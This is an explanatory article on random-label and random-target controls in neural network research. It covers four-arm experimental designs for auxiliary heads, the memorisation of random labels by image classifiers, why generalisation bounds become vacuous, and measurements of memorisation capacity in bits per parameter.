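# Random-label and random-target controls: separating the effect of supervision from the effect of added network capacity

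## What does a random-target control compare?

Researchers use a random-target control to find out why a neural network got better at its original task after they added extra layers and an extra target to predict. The extra target may have carried useful information, but the larger size, the additional computation or training on a second task might each have helped by itself. In the control, researchers train the same enlarged network in the same way, but replace the true extra targets with noise. If the improvement remains, it did not depend on the information in the targets.

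Doctors face the same problem when patients improve after an operation. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) describes trials in which doctors randomly assign patients to a real or a sham procedure. Both groups receive much of the same procedure and background care, but the sham omits the component under test.

### How a network learns from labelled examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's output is the prediction. The small image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) have between 1.2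 and 1.7 million parameters. The larger of DeepSeek's two V4 language models (2026) has 1.6 trillion.

For example, the malicious software detector in *ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau and colleagues, 2019) takes 1,024 numbers describing a program file. Five blocks of layers turn these into 512 new numbers, and an output layer turns those into an estimated probability that the file is malicious. Each training file also has a label, the correct answer, which is 1 if five or more antivirus vendors flagged the file and 0 if at most one did.

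Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For this detector, the loss on one file is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives a malicious file a 0.9 probability of being malicious, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss would change, for each parameter, if that parameter rose slightly. A training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. It computes the gradient backwards from the output, so the corrections to each layer come from the outputs downstream of it. The trained network is ultimately judged on unseen examples. Rudd and colleagues, for instance, trained on about 9 million files and tested on about 7 million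 that first appeared later.

### Several changes at once

A network's supervision is the information it gets from the targets it learns to predict. An auxiliary head adds supervision through a few extra output layers that learn a second target alongside the main task. Rudd and colleagues attached several such heads to their malware detector. One predicted how many vendors had flagged a file, nine predicted the verdicts of individual vendors, and eleven predicted descriptive tags such as "ransomware". The heads and the main output all took the same 512 numbers as input. The total loss was the main loss plus 0.1 times each auxiliary loss. With all the heads, the detector caught 92.2 per cent of malicious files at one false alarm per thousand harmless files, compared with 86.4 per cent without them.

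The vendor counts and tags may explain the improvement, since they describe the files more fully than a yes-or-no label does. But the training network also had more parameters and performed more computation at every step, and its shared layers received gradients from about twenty losses instead of one.

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) lists ways an extra output might help even if its target is unrelated to the main task. Its gradient can act as noise on the shared layers, and some noise in training is known to improve performance on new data. Extra outputs also increase the effective learning rate, the size of the training steps, in the early layers relative to the later ones. And because the tasks share a hidden layer, less of that layer's capacity is left for the main task, which could reduce overfitting. Capacity here means how many arbitrary input-to-label assignments a network can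 fit, not its parameter count. This last explanation is the opposite of the usual suspicion that the bigger network did better because it had more capacity. Rudd and colleagues also considered that extra losses might speed up training by making the gradient larger.

An improvement after adding an auxiliary head is weak evidence that the head's target was informative. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier with auxiliary heads on its intermediate layers, each with a loss weight of 0.3. The heads were meant to strengthen the gradient reaching the early layers and to act as regularisers, reducing overfitting. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) reported that training with and without an auxiliary head looked virtually identical until late in the run, when the network with the head pulled slightly ahead. Removing the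 lower of the two heads did no harm. The paper dropped the explanation about early gradients but kept the one about regularisation. The heads predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output, so the slight improvement came without any new labels.

### Four arms

Caruana points out that there are many rival explanations, so instead of testing them one at a time, he randomly shuffled the extra targets among the training examples. Shuffling preserves how often each target value occurs but removes its relationship to the inputs. If the benefit comes merely from having more outputs, it should remain when the targets are shuffled.

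A random target is noise that replaces a training signal, and shuffled targets are one kind. A full comparison needs four experimental conditions, or arms. Suppose a team inserts two layers just before the output of an image classifier and also trains those layers to predict a second target. The accuracies below are invented.

| Arm | Layers | Extra target | Accuracy on new images (invented) | Change from the arm above |
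|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | original | none | 80% | |
| b | original + extra | none | 81% | +1 |
| c (noise arm) | original + extra | random | 79.5% | −1.5 |
| d (true-target arm) | original + extra | true | 84% | +4.5 |

The total gain is 4 points. The added layers contribute 1 point. Training the enlarged network to fit noise then subtracts 1.5 points, which is plausible because networks can fit even random labels and may use capacity to do so. Replacing the noise with true targets adds 4.5 points.

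That last figure is larger than both the whole improvement and the 3 points that separate the true-target arm from the arm with no extra target. It is the sum of two differences, d − c = (d − b) + (b − c), or 4.5 = 3 + 1.5. The 1.5 points are harm done by the noise, which the comparison with noise counts as part of the true targets' apparent contribution. A paper that reported only arms c and d could lead readers to credit the targets with 4.5 points, although adding them to the larger network gains only 3.

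Which difference matters depends on the decision. A team that has built the extra layers and is wondering whether to pay for the extra labels needs d − b. Someone choosing between the old system and the complete new one needs only d − a. The comparison with noise, d − c, serves a more scientific purpose. It measures how much it matters that the target is really connected to the input, given that the network must fit some second target of this form. It equals the practical value of the target only if training on noise has no effect. But noise does have effects, and it can even help, as in the experiments of Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where meaningless targets matched or beat the true ones. Sham procedures have the same weakness. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* notes that a patient's negative expectations can worsen symptoms after a procedure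 with no active component.

The 1 point attributed to the added layers is their effect without a second target. With the true target, the same layers might add much more, because they give the network somewhere to compute what the target requires. The table cannot separate this joint effect from the effect of the target alone. Separating them would take a fifth arm that trains the original layers on the true extra target through the smallest possible output.

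The subtraction also assumes that the arms are alike in everything else. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to carry out small programs such as shifting the rows and columns of a grid. Auxiliary heads predicted the exact state of the grid after each step. The controls kept these heads but made their targets random, shuffled, corrupted or scrambled, except for one control that had no extra target and trained for 1.5 times as many steps. On the hardest grid test, which used larger grids and longer programs than in training, the true-target arm got 22.5 per cent of answers exactly right, the altered-target controls got between 3.4 and 5.2 per cent, and a network with no extra target got 22.4 per cent. The gap between true and altered targets is therefore not decisive evidence that the true targets helped.

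The likely reason is the positional encoding, the method a transformer uses to track each item's position in a sequence. The true-target arm used a newer method called RoPE. Without any extra target, switching to RoPE raised the score on this test from 4.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the controls scored about the same as the older encoding. Even the control with no extra target and more training reached only 5 per cent. So the gap of 17 points or more between true and altered targets seems to be almost entirely an effect of RoPE, and d − b, which holds the encoding constant, is 0.1 points. On programs that were longer but used grids of familiar size, the true targets did add a modest 2.4 points over RoPE alone, but the mismatched controls provide no evidence for or against that gain.

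### Layers that stay and heads that go

In the invented example, the extra layers lie on the main path, which runs from the input to the output that the researchers evaluate. These layers remain in the finished network and can add capacity to it, so arm b can differ from arm a because of the added capacity alone.

Most auxiliary heads are different. They branch off to the side, and engineers discard them after training, as the designers of GoogLeNet did. Write θ for the parameters of the shared layers, w for those of the main output and φ for those of the head. With a weight λ on the auxiliary loss, training minimises

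L = L_main(θ, w) + λ · L_aux(θ, φ),

and the gradient that reaches the shared layers is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L_main/∂θ + λ · ∂L_aux/∂θ.

The finished predictor consists of θ and w. Since φ is discarded, the head adds no capacity to the predictor, whatever the head's size. The head affects the predictor only through the second term of the gradient, which changes how the shared layers develop. *Aux-NAS* (2024) uses this fact in its design. During training, its main network receives gradients from an auxiliary branch but never takes the branch's features as input, so engineers can remove the branch afterwards.

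Arm b is nearly redundant for a discarded head, because a head without a target has no loss. The second term is then zero, and the shared layers train exactly as in the original network. That leaves three arms, which Rudd and colleagues compared to test whether their gains came from a better internal representation or from regularisation. In their noise arm, the extra head predicted an arbitrary bit computed from each file's contents. They also gave one head a second copy of the malware label, which enlarges the gradient without adding information. Neither version detected significantly more malware than the plain network.

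A target that is not used after training can still improve the main prediction. *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, by Caruana and de Sa, shows this with a toy problem. The network receives two numbers, A and B, each as a ten-digit binary code, and must predict a smooth function of A + B from only 50 training examples. The extra feature is the same function of A − B. The two are almost uncorrelated, so the feature was little use as an additional input, where it changed the average error only from 0.0648 to 0.0647. When the network had to predict the feature as an additional output, the error fell to 0.0631, a gain of about 2.6 per cent that was small but statistically significant over 50 trials. Both functions require the network to decode A and B first, and training on the second output improved that decoding in the shared hidden layer. The gain did not come from the extra output reducing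 the capacity available for the main task, because all the networks improved when they had more hidden units.

Developers now train large language models with auxiliary targets of this sort. A language model ordinarily learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Multi-token prediction adds modules that predict tokens further ahead, and DeepSeek kept this method for its V4 models. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller head, which predicts the model's own internal states a few positions ahead and adds at most 1 per cent to the parameters. The method discards this head after training, so the finished model needs no extra parameters or computation.

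Training on true targets can also make a model worse. Among the models of about 1.5 billion parameters that Czinczoll and colleagues compared, one with DeepSeek-style prediction modules averaged 35.8 on a suite of 22 language tests, while one with ordinary next-token training averaged 40.4. The model with the modules had seen 13.6 per cent more text, because the researchers set the amount of training data in proportion to the number of parameters. Predicting distant tokens may have made the shared layers worse at predicting the next one, or any second gradient of that strength may have had the same effect. A control with the same modules and amount of text, but random targets, would help to separate these explanations.

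## How well can a network fit labels that carry no information?

Large networks can fit the random targets in a noise arm almost perfectly, even though the targets contain no rule to learn. They do this by memorisation, fitting training examples individually without a rule that carries over to new ones. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed how easily standard image classifiers do this.

### Random labels on real photographs

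Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two sets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained multilayer perceptrons, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The convolutional networks were smaller versions of AlexNet and of Inception, a family of designs that includes GoogLeNet. On ImageNet they trained a full-sized Inception V3.

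The main experiment replaced every training label with a randomly chosen class. Each image kept the same random label throughout training. The architecture, the training algorithm and its settings were the same as for the true labels. The table gives percentage accuracy without explicit regularisation (the usual measures added to reduce overfitting).

| Data and network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
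|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron with three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron with one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Training accuracy is nearly the same for true and random labels. Test accuracy on random labels is at chance, about 10 per cent with ten classes and 0.1 per cent with 1,000. The generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, grew from 14 to 90 points in the small Inception network, although only the labels had changed. On ImageNet, the network learned 95 per cent of more than a million random labels with settings that nobody had tuned for them, so it could probably have learned more.

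The CIFAR-10 networks all fit random labels about equally well, but their test accuracy on true labels ranges from 51 to 86 per cent. How well a network fits random labels is therefore a poor guide to how well it will generalise.

Fitting random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The loss was slow to start falling, but then it fell quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the images. They rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, rearranged each image differently, or replaced the pixels with random numbers of matching mean and variance. The networks still fit the training data, and they started to converge sooner on the individually rearranged and purely random images than on photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to assign them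 arbitrary labels.

In experiments with partly corrupted labels, each CIFAR-10 label was replaced by a random class with probability p. At p = 0.5, about 55 per cent of the labels are still correct, because one replacement in ten restores the true class by chance. The networks fit the whole training set at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards the 90 per cent of random guessing as p increased. A network can evidently learn the pattern in the correct labels and memorise the wrong ones in the same training run.

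### Does regularisation prevent memorisation?

The usual measures against overfitting may be what stops a network from memorising real data. Weight decay penalises large parameters, dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, and data augmentation trains on altered images, such as crops and reflections.

These measures improve accuracy on true labels, but the networks reach most of that accuracy without them. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, all three measures together raised Inception V3's accuracy from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent, and augmentation alone raised it to 72.95 per cent.

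Explicit regularisation did little to stop networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still learned 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels. The small Inception network learned all the random CIFAR-10 labels under weight decay, and more than 99 per cent under augmentation once the researchers had changed a decay setting and trained for longer. The exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help a network generalise but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

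### How few weights are enough

The same paper contains a proof that memorisation does not take a very large network. For any n distinct points with d coordinates each, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights outputs any chosen value at every point. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The network computes

c(z) = w₁ · max(a·z − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ · max(a·z − bₙ, 0),

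where a is a list of d weights that all the hidden units share, b₁ to bₙ are thresholds, and w₁ to wₙ are output weights.

The weights in a reduce each point z to a single number, x = a·z. Because the points are distinct, we can choose a so that these numbers all differ. If we sort them in increasing order and set the thresholds so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on, the lowest point activates one hidden unit and each later point activates one more than the point before it. We can therefore set the output weights one at a time, choosing each to correct the output at its own point without changing the outputs at earlier points.

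Take the points (0, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4), with the arbitrary labels 1, 0 and 1. With a = (1, 1) the points become 2, 4 and 6, and the thresholds can be 1, 3 and 5. The output weights must satisfy

w₁ = 1,
3w₁ + w₂ = 0,
5w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ = 1,

which gives 1, −3 and 5. If the third label were 0 instead, only w₃ would change, from 5 to 4. The network has two weights in a, three thresholds and three output weights, and 2 × 3 + 2 = 8.

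The researchers cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so each image consists of 2,352 numbers. For images of this size, 102,352 weights would be enough to fit any labels for all 50,000 images, and the smallest network in the table has 1.2 million. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training would find them. The experiments show that training does find weights that fit random labels.

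### Why standard guarantees become empty

Researchers use statistical learning theory to try to bound the generalisation gap in advance. The usual reasoning is that if a learner chooses from a restricted class of functions and one of them fits the training data well, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. A coincidental fit is more likely in a richer class, so the bound depends on a measure of richness.

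One such measure is the empirical Rademacher complexity, which is itself a random-label test. Take n inputs x₁ to xₙ and a class H of functions that answer +1 or −1 to each. Toss a coin for every input to get random labels σ₁ to σₙ, also +1 or −1, and find the function in H that agrees with them best. The complexity is the average agreement over all possible tosses:

R(H) = average over σ of the largest value, among h in H, of (1/n) · [σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)].

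Suppose there are three inputs, x₁ < x₂ < x₃, and H contains the rules that output +1 above some cut-off and −1 below it. Three coin flips can label the inputs in eight ways. The rules can reproduce four of these exactly, (−,−,−), (−,−,+), (−,+,+) and (+,+,+), for an agreement of 1. For the other four, such as (+,−,+), the best rule gets two labels right and one wrong, for an agreement of (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The complexity is the average over all eight labellings, (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 8 = 2/3. It can range from 0, for a class with only one function, to 1, for a class that can reproduce all eight labellings.

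A standard theorem turns this number into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, every function in H satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.02. If the complexity were 0.05, a classifier with no training errors would be guaranteed a test error of at most 7 per cent. If the class can fit every random labelling, its complexity is 1 and the bound rises to 102 per cent, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

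Zhang and colleagues expect a Rademacher complexity close to 1 for the networks they tested. This is a slight extrapolation, from a few random labellings with ten or 1,000 classes to all labellings with two classes. Two-layer networks with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, so their complexity is exactly 1.

Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs and the class of functions but not on the true labels, so it is the same whether a network trains on true or random labels. With two classes, a network that has fitted random labels has no training errors and a test error of 50 per cent. Any valid bound on the gap between training and test error that ignores the labels must also hold for this network, so it cannot be below 50 percentage points, even for a network whose actual gap is small.

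Two other traditional measures fail for similar reasons. For these networks, the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way) is too large to give a useful bound. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example changes, also does not depend on the labels. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) ask what a network's training performance reveals about its performance on new examples. They summarise the answer from the 2016 experiments as possibly "nothing at all".

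### Random labels as an older measuring tool

Researchers had used random labels to measure capacity long before 2016. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied a unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of d inputs. He found that it can fit a random two-class labelling of 2d random patterns with probability one half. When d is large, the probability drops abruptly from nearly one to nearly zero as the number of patterns passes 2d, so the capacity is two patterns per weight. Multilayer networks have no such simple formula, so Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, estimated their capacity by experiment. According to McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, the method is to generate 2n labelled examples, reverse the labels of half of them,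 train a classifier on the whole set and compare its error on the two halves, counting the original labels as correct. A classifier with enough capacity to fit every label gets the unchanged half entirely right and the reversed half entirely wrong, so its error rates differ by 1. As n increases, the difference shrinks along a known curve, and fitting that curve to the measurements gives the VC dimension. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* (2000) used a closely related quantity, also computed by training with some labels flipped, to choose between models of different complexity. The new finding in 2016 was that networks could fit noise completely and still generalise well from true labels.

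### How learning real data differs from fitting noise

The 2016 experiments show that the networks have enough capacity to memorise their training sets and that ordinary training can make them do so. They do not show that a network memorises when it trains on true labels, since a network that can memorise may still learn a rule where there is one. The labels still matter, because replacing the true ones with random ones reduced the small Inception network's accuracy on new images from 86 per cent to chance.

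In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) investigated whether networks memorise real data. They defined memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and looked for signs of the same behaviour in networks trained on real data. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network for a single pass through the data, 100 times, each from different random starting parameters. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if it first learns common patterns that some examples fit better than others. When the inputs were noise, how often the network got each example right varied no more than it would by chance. With real images and random labels, it varied more than chance would explain, so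 even here the network was using some patterns that the images shared.

The researchers also measured how much a small change to one training example would affect the loss later in training. On real data only some examples had much influence, whereas on random data nearly all did. A network that memorises has to rely on every example, since none helps to predict another. The test used only 1,000 shrunken images of digits and a small network with two layers of 16 units.

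The most informative experiment mixed real and random labels. When 20 to 80 per cent of the training labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined. The network had learned the general patterns first and memorised the noise afterwards. The function it computed also became more irregular as it went from fitting real data to fitting noise. Arpit and colleagues measured this by the share of images whose predicted class changed when the pixels were altered too slightly for a person to notice, and that share rose greatly.

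They also trained networks with each type of regularisation at many different strengths. Some types, dropout above all, could hold down training accuracy on random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. So regularisation can hinder memorisation if it is strong enough, even though the ordinary settings of 2016 mostly did not prevent it.

Networks probably memorise some examples even when the labels are true. The small Inception network classified all of its training images correctly but only 86 per cent of new ones. So for roughly one training image in seven, the network probably gave the correct answer only because that image was in the training set. The evidence suggests that a network learns common patterns first and then memorises many of the examples that do not fit them.

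A later comparison of trained networks also suggests that true and random labels lead networks to learn different kinds of functions. In *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021) trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet101, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they made no training errors, with true labels and with random ones. They then approximated each network by a linear function around each of many training images and measured how varied these functions were. For all four combinations of architecture and dataset, the network trained on true labels had the less complex function. The measure is crude and does not work across architectures, since ResNet101 scored as less complex than VGG16 but generalised worse. But the two networks in each pair have the same architecture, so the difference in complexity must come from the labels.

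### What networks do after memorising the same labels

In *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026), Attri and Guth measured how memorisation on CIFAR-10 changes with the size of the network and of the dataset. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 images, using true labels, random labels or images made of random pixels.

The width a network needed to fit its training set grew roughly as a power of the number of images. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the exponent was between 0.2 and 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels and between 0.5 and 0.7 for random pixels. With an exponent of 0.4, a network must be about three times as wide to memorise 16 times as many random labels. It then has about nine times as many parameters, because the number of parameters in these networks grows roughly with the square of the width.

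For networks of four times the base width, Attri and Guth also counted the passes through the data that it took to reach 95 per cent training accuracy. A simple formula described the results:

passes = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training images. With the fixed settings, a was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. For random labels this works out at about 59 passes with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. Each image needed fewer presentations when the network had more unrelated images to memorise.

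Attri and Guth call this counter-intuitive and infer that networks do not learn arbitrary associations independently of one another. The formula would also fit if training needs a start-up phase of about 700 steps, which takes up fewer passes when each pass is longer. With batches of 108 images, one pass takes n/108 training steps, so b/n passes amount to about 700 steps whatever the size of the dataset. A start-up phase would also explain why b is nearly the same for true labels and for noise. The number of passes still fell when the researchers enlarged the batches along with the dataset, but they raised the learning rate in proportion, which would make a start-up phase take fewer passes too.

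In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, larger datasets took more passes to fit, especially when they contained noise. Those experiments used different networks and trained them to 100 per cent accuracy, and a network near its capacity limit may slow down where a wider one does not. Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and offer their formula as a summary of their measurements, not a general law.

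For their other main result, they trained 20 networks on the same images with the same random labels, changing only the random starting parameters. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, each network grew more confident as training went on, but they increasingly disagreed with one another. Another 20 networks, trained on true labels, disagreed little on either set. Memorising networks therefore do not all use the same measure of similarity to give each new image the label of its most similar training image, since they would then have agreed.

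Cover had found something similar for his single unit in 1964. After the unit fits a random labelling, a new pattern is often ambiguous because different weights that fit all the training patterns can put it in different classes. Only a large number of training patterns removes the ambiguity. Likewise, two runs in a noise arm can fit the same random targets perfectly and still compute different functions.

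On random-pixel images, the 20 networks disagreed about as much as if each had picked its answers independently, but on photographs with random labels they disagreed somewhat less. The structure of the photographs still influenced what the networks computed, which is consistent with the shared patterns reported in 2017. Training on random labels might therefore produce features that are somewhat useful for other tasks.

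## What do extra layers add to the capacity to fit noise?

Added layers on the main path may improve a network simply by adding capacity. To measure how much they add, researchers train the network with and without the layers on the same random labels and compare how many labels each version fits. The difference measures how much the layers change the network's ability to memorise under that training procedure.

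### Testing one component

*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, lets a network compute functions that it otherwise could not. For each example, layer normalisation takes a layer's outputs, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, mainly to stabilise training.

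They began with networks that have no nonlinear functions such as ReLUs. Each layer only multiplies and adds, so a stack of layers can compute only what a single layer can. They assigned each CIFAR-10 image a random class and used the same labels for every network. After a search over many training settings, the best single layer fit 18.51 per cent of the labels, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The table shows the highest percentage of labels fit at several depths.

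| Depth | Linear layers only | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.37 | 20.45 |
| 4 | 17.00 | 27.97 |
| 8 | 17.02 | 39.39 |
| 10 | 16.98 | 31.12 |
| 14 | 15.19 | 55.58 |

Each hidden layer has 256 units, so each extra layer adds about 66,000 parameters. Without normalisation, these parameters added no capacity, and the fit fell slightly with depth, probably because deeper networks are harder to train. Normalisation adds very few parameters but tripled the fit. These figures also depend on how well training went, as the dip at ten layers shows, and each setting ran with only one random seed.

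A simplified version of an example from the paper shows how normalisation can do this. Suppose the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to another. No cut-off on a weighted sum of the coordinates separates the two classes. A linear layer can turn each point (x, y) into the pair (x − y, 1), which is (0, 1) for both points in the first class and (−1, 1) or (1, 1) for those in the second. Dividing each pair by its length leaves the second number at 1 for the first class but lowers it to about 0.71 for the second, so a cut-off on that number separates the classes. Layer normalisation divides in a similar way. Batch normalisation standardises each unit across a batch of examples, and in the same experiments it never beat the single linear layer.

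The result also depends on the images. On MNIST with random labels, layer normalisation raised the best fit only from 15.38 to 19.44 per cent, and it took at least eight layers to beat the single linear layer. This is probably because handwritten examples of the same digit look alike.

When Ni and colleagues split the 256 units into 16 groups and normalised each group separately, networks with eight layers fit all the random CIFAR-10 labels. Once a network fits every label, the test cannot measure any capacity that further layers add. Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that most modern image classifiers already fit every random label on CIFAR-10, so measuring what more layers add to them would require a larger set of random labels.

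### What theory predicts for parameters and depth

The two-layer construction in the 2016 paper needs about 2N parameters to fit any labels on N points, but deeper networks can fit them with far fewer. The theory covers only what a network can represent, not whether training can find the weights that represent it.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a ReLU network can memorize N labeled points with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the points are not too close together. For a million points, √N is a thousand. If depth is limited to L layers, about N/L parameters are enough.

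Memorising a million yes-or-no labels with only a thousand parameters requires very precise parameters. The labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to store about a thousand bits, whereas training software usually gives a parameter 16 or 32. Vardi and colleagues proved that no network can memorise N labels with far fewer than N parameters unless its parameters are this precise.

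*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that a network of width W and depth L can memorise about W²L² moderately separated points, ignoring logarithmic factors. Such a network has roughly W²L parameters. In theory, doubling either the width or the depth therefore quadruples the number of points the network can memorise, but doubling the depth only doubles the number of parameters, while doubling the width quadruples it.

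### Capacity in bits per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much trained transformers store. The researchers trained small language models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A model that gives a sequence the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If that comes to 100 bits, the model has stored 604 bits about the sequence. The total stored over all sequences grows with the dataset and then levels off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity.

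These are the results for models of width 256 with 16-bit parameters.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Capacity (million bits) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 7.76 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.70 | 13.0 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 6.86 | 25.1 | 3.65 |

Going from two layers to eight adds 4.74 million parameters and 17.3 million bits of capacity, or about 3.7 bits for each new parameter. In these models, then, extra layers added capacity only in proportion to their parameter count. The average over all widths and depths was 3.51 bits per parameter. With 32-bit parameters it rose only to 3.83, so ordinary training makes little use of the precision that the theoretical constructions rely on. These figures are lower bounds, since training may miss the best parameters.

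Later studies found different rates. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that predict one random label for each input. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, got between 0.5 and 1 for random binary sequences. Both again found that capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

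Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute this proportionality. Their models memorised random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and had to get every fact right. The width a one-layer model needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had, the required width grew much faster, roughly as the number of facts to the three-quarters power. A capacity measurement can therefore reflect poor tuning as much as the network's limits.

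In their main result, capacity is close to proportional to the number of parameters if we count the table of learned numbers, which gains a row for every new subject or object. For the largest dataset, this table held 99 per cent of all the parameters. With the table included, the six largest datasets all gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues also varied the depth from one layer to 16, at a width of only eight. Capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers. In one formula that fits the data, capacity is proportional to depth raised to the power of 0.65, so doubling the depth multiplies capacity by about 1.6. The theoretical factor is four, and the factor in the models of Morris and colleagues was close to two. However, the deeper networks used most of their training allowance and might have stored more with longer training.

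How much noise added parameters can fit also depends on where they are added. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters (small sets of new weights added to a frozen language model) on the same kind of random sequences. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, one modified the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and stored 2.03 bits per parameter. The other modified the layers that process each position separately and stored 3.06. Training all the model's weights gave 3.95 bits per parameter. Stopping after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measured values by 14 to 34 per cent.

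A bottleneck elsewhere in the network can also make capacity look lower than it is. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen model with random weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model. The random model's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2 per cent. With one extra trainable number to rescale those outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, so it did not need pretrained features.

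### Measuring memorisation inside a network

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how much a network memorises while it learns a real task, which none of the previous measurements shows. They trained an image classifier on true labels and attached an extra head that had to predict a fixed random label for each training image. Only the head received gradients from the random-label loss, so, unlike the network in a noise arm, the classifier developed exactly as it would have without the head.

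The main experiment trained ViT-B/32, an image transformer with 12 blocks, on ImageNet. Each of the 1.28 million training images got one of 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images shared each label. The head was a single layer that took the network's final features. By the end of training, it predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001 per cent by chance. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before accuracy on training and test images started to diverge, at around the twentieth pass through the data.

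The researchers then attached a separate head after each block. The head after the first block could predict almost none of the random labels, and accuracy rose with depth, even though later layers have discarded more of the image. This is because a single-layer head can only use information that a weighted sum can pick out, and the later blocks make it much easier to tell individual images apart in this way.

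Because the head and the network train together, low accuracy early on could mean that the head has not had time to learn. To check this, Becker and colleagues froze the network after each pass through the data and trained a new head on its features. The new head failed to fit the labels on an untrained network, and its accuracy stayed low on networks from early in training. The later rise in accuracy therefore comes from changes in the network's features. The early features may still contain the information needed to fit the labels, but a head of this kind could not learn to use it in the training it got.

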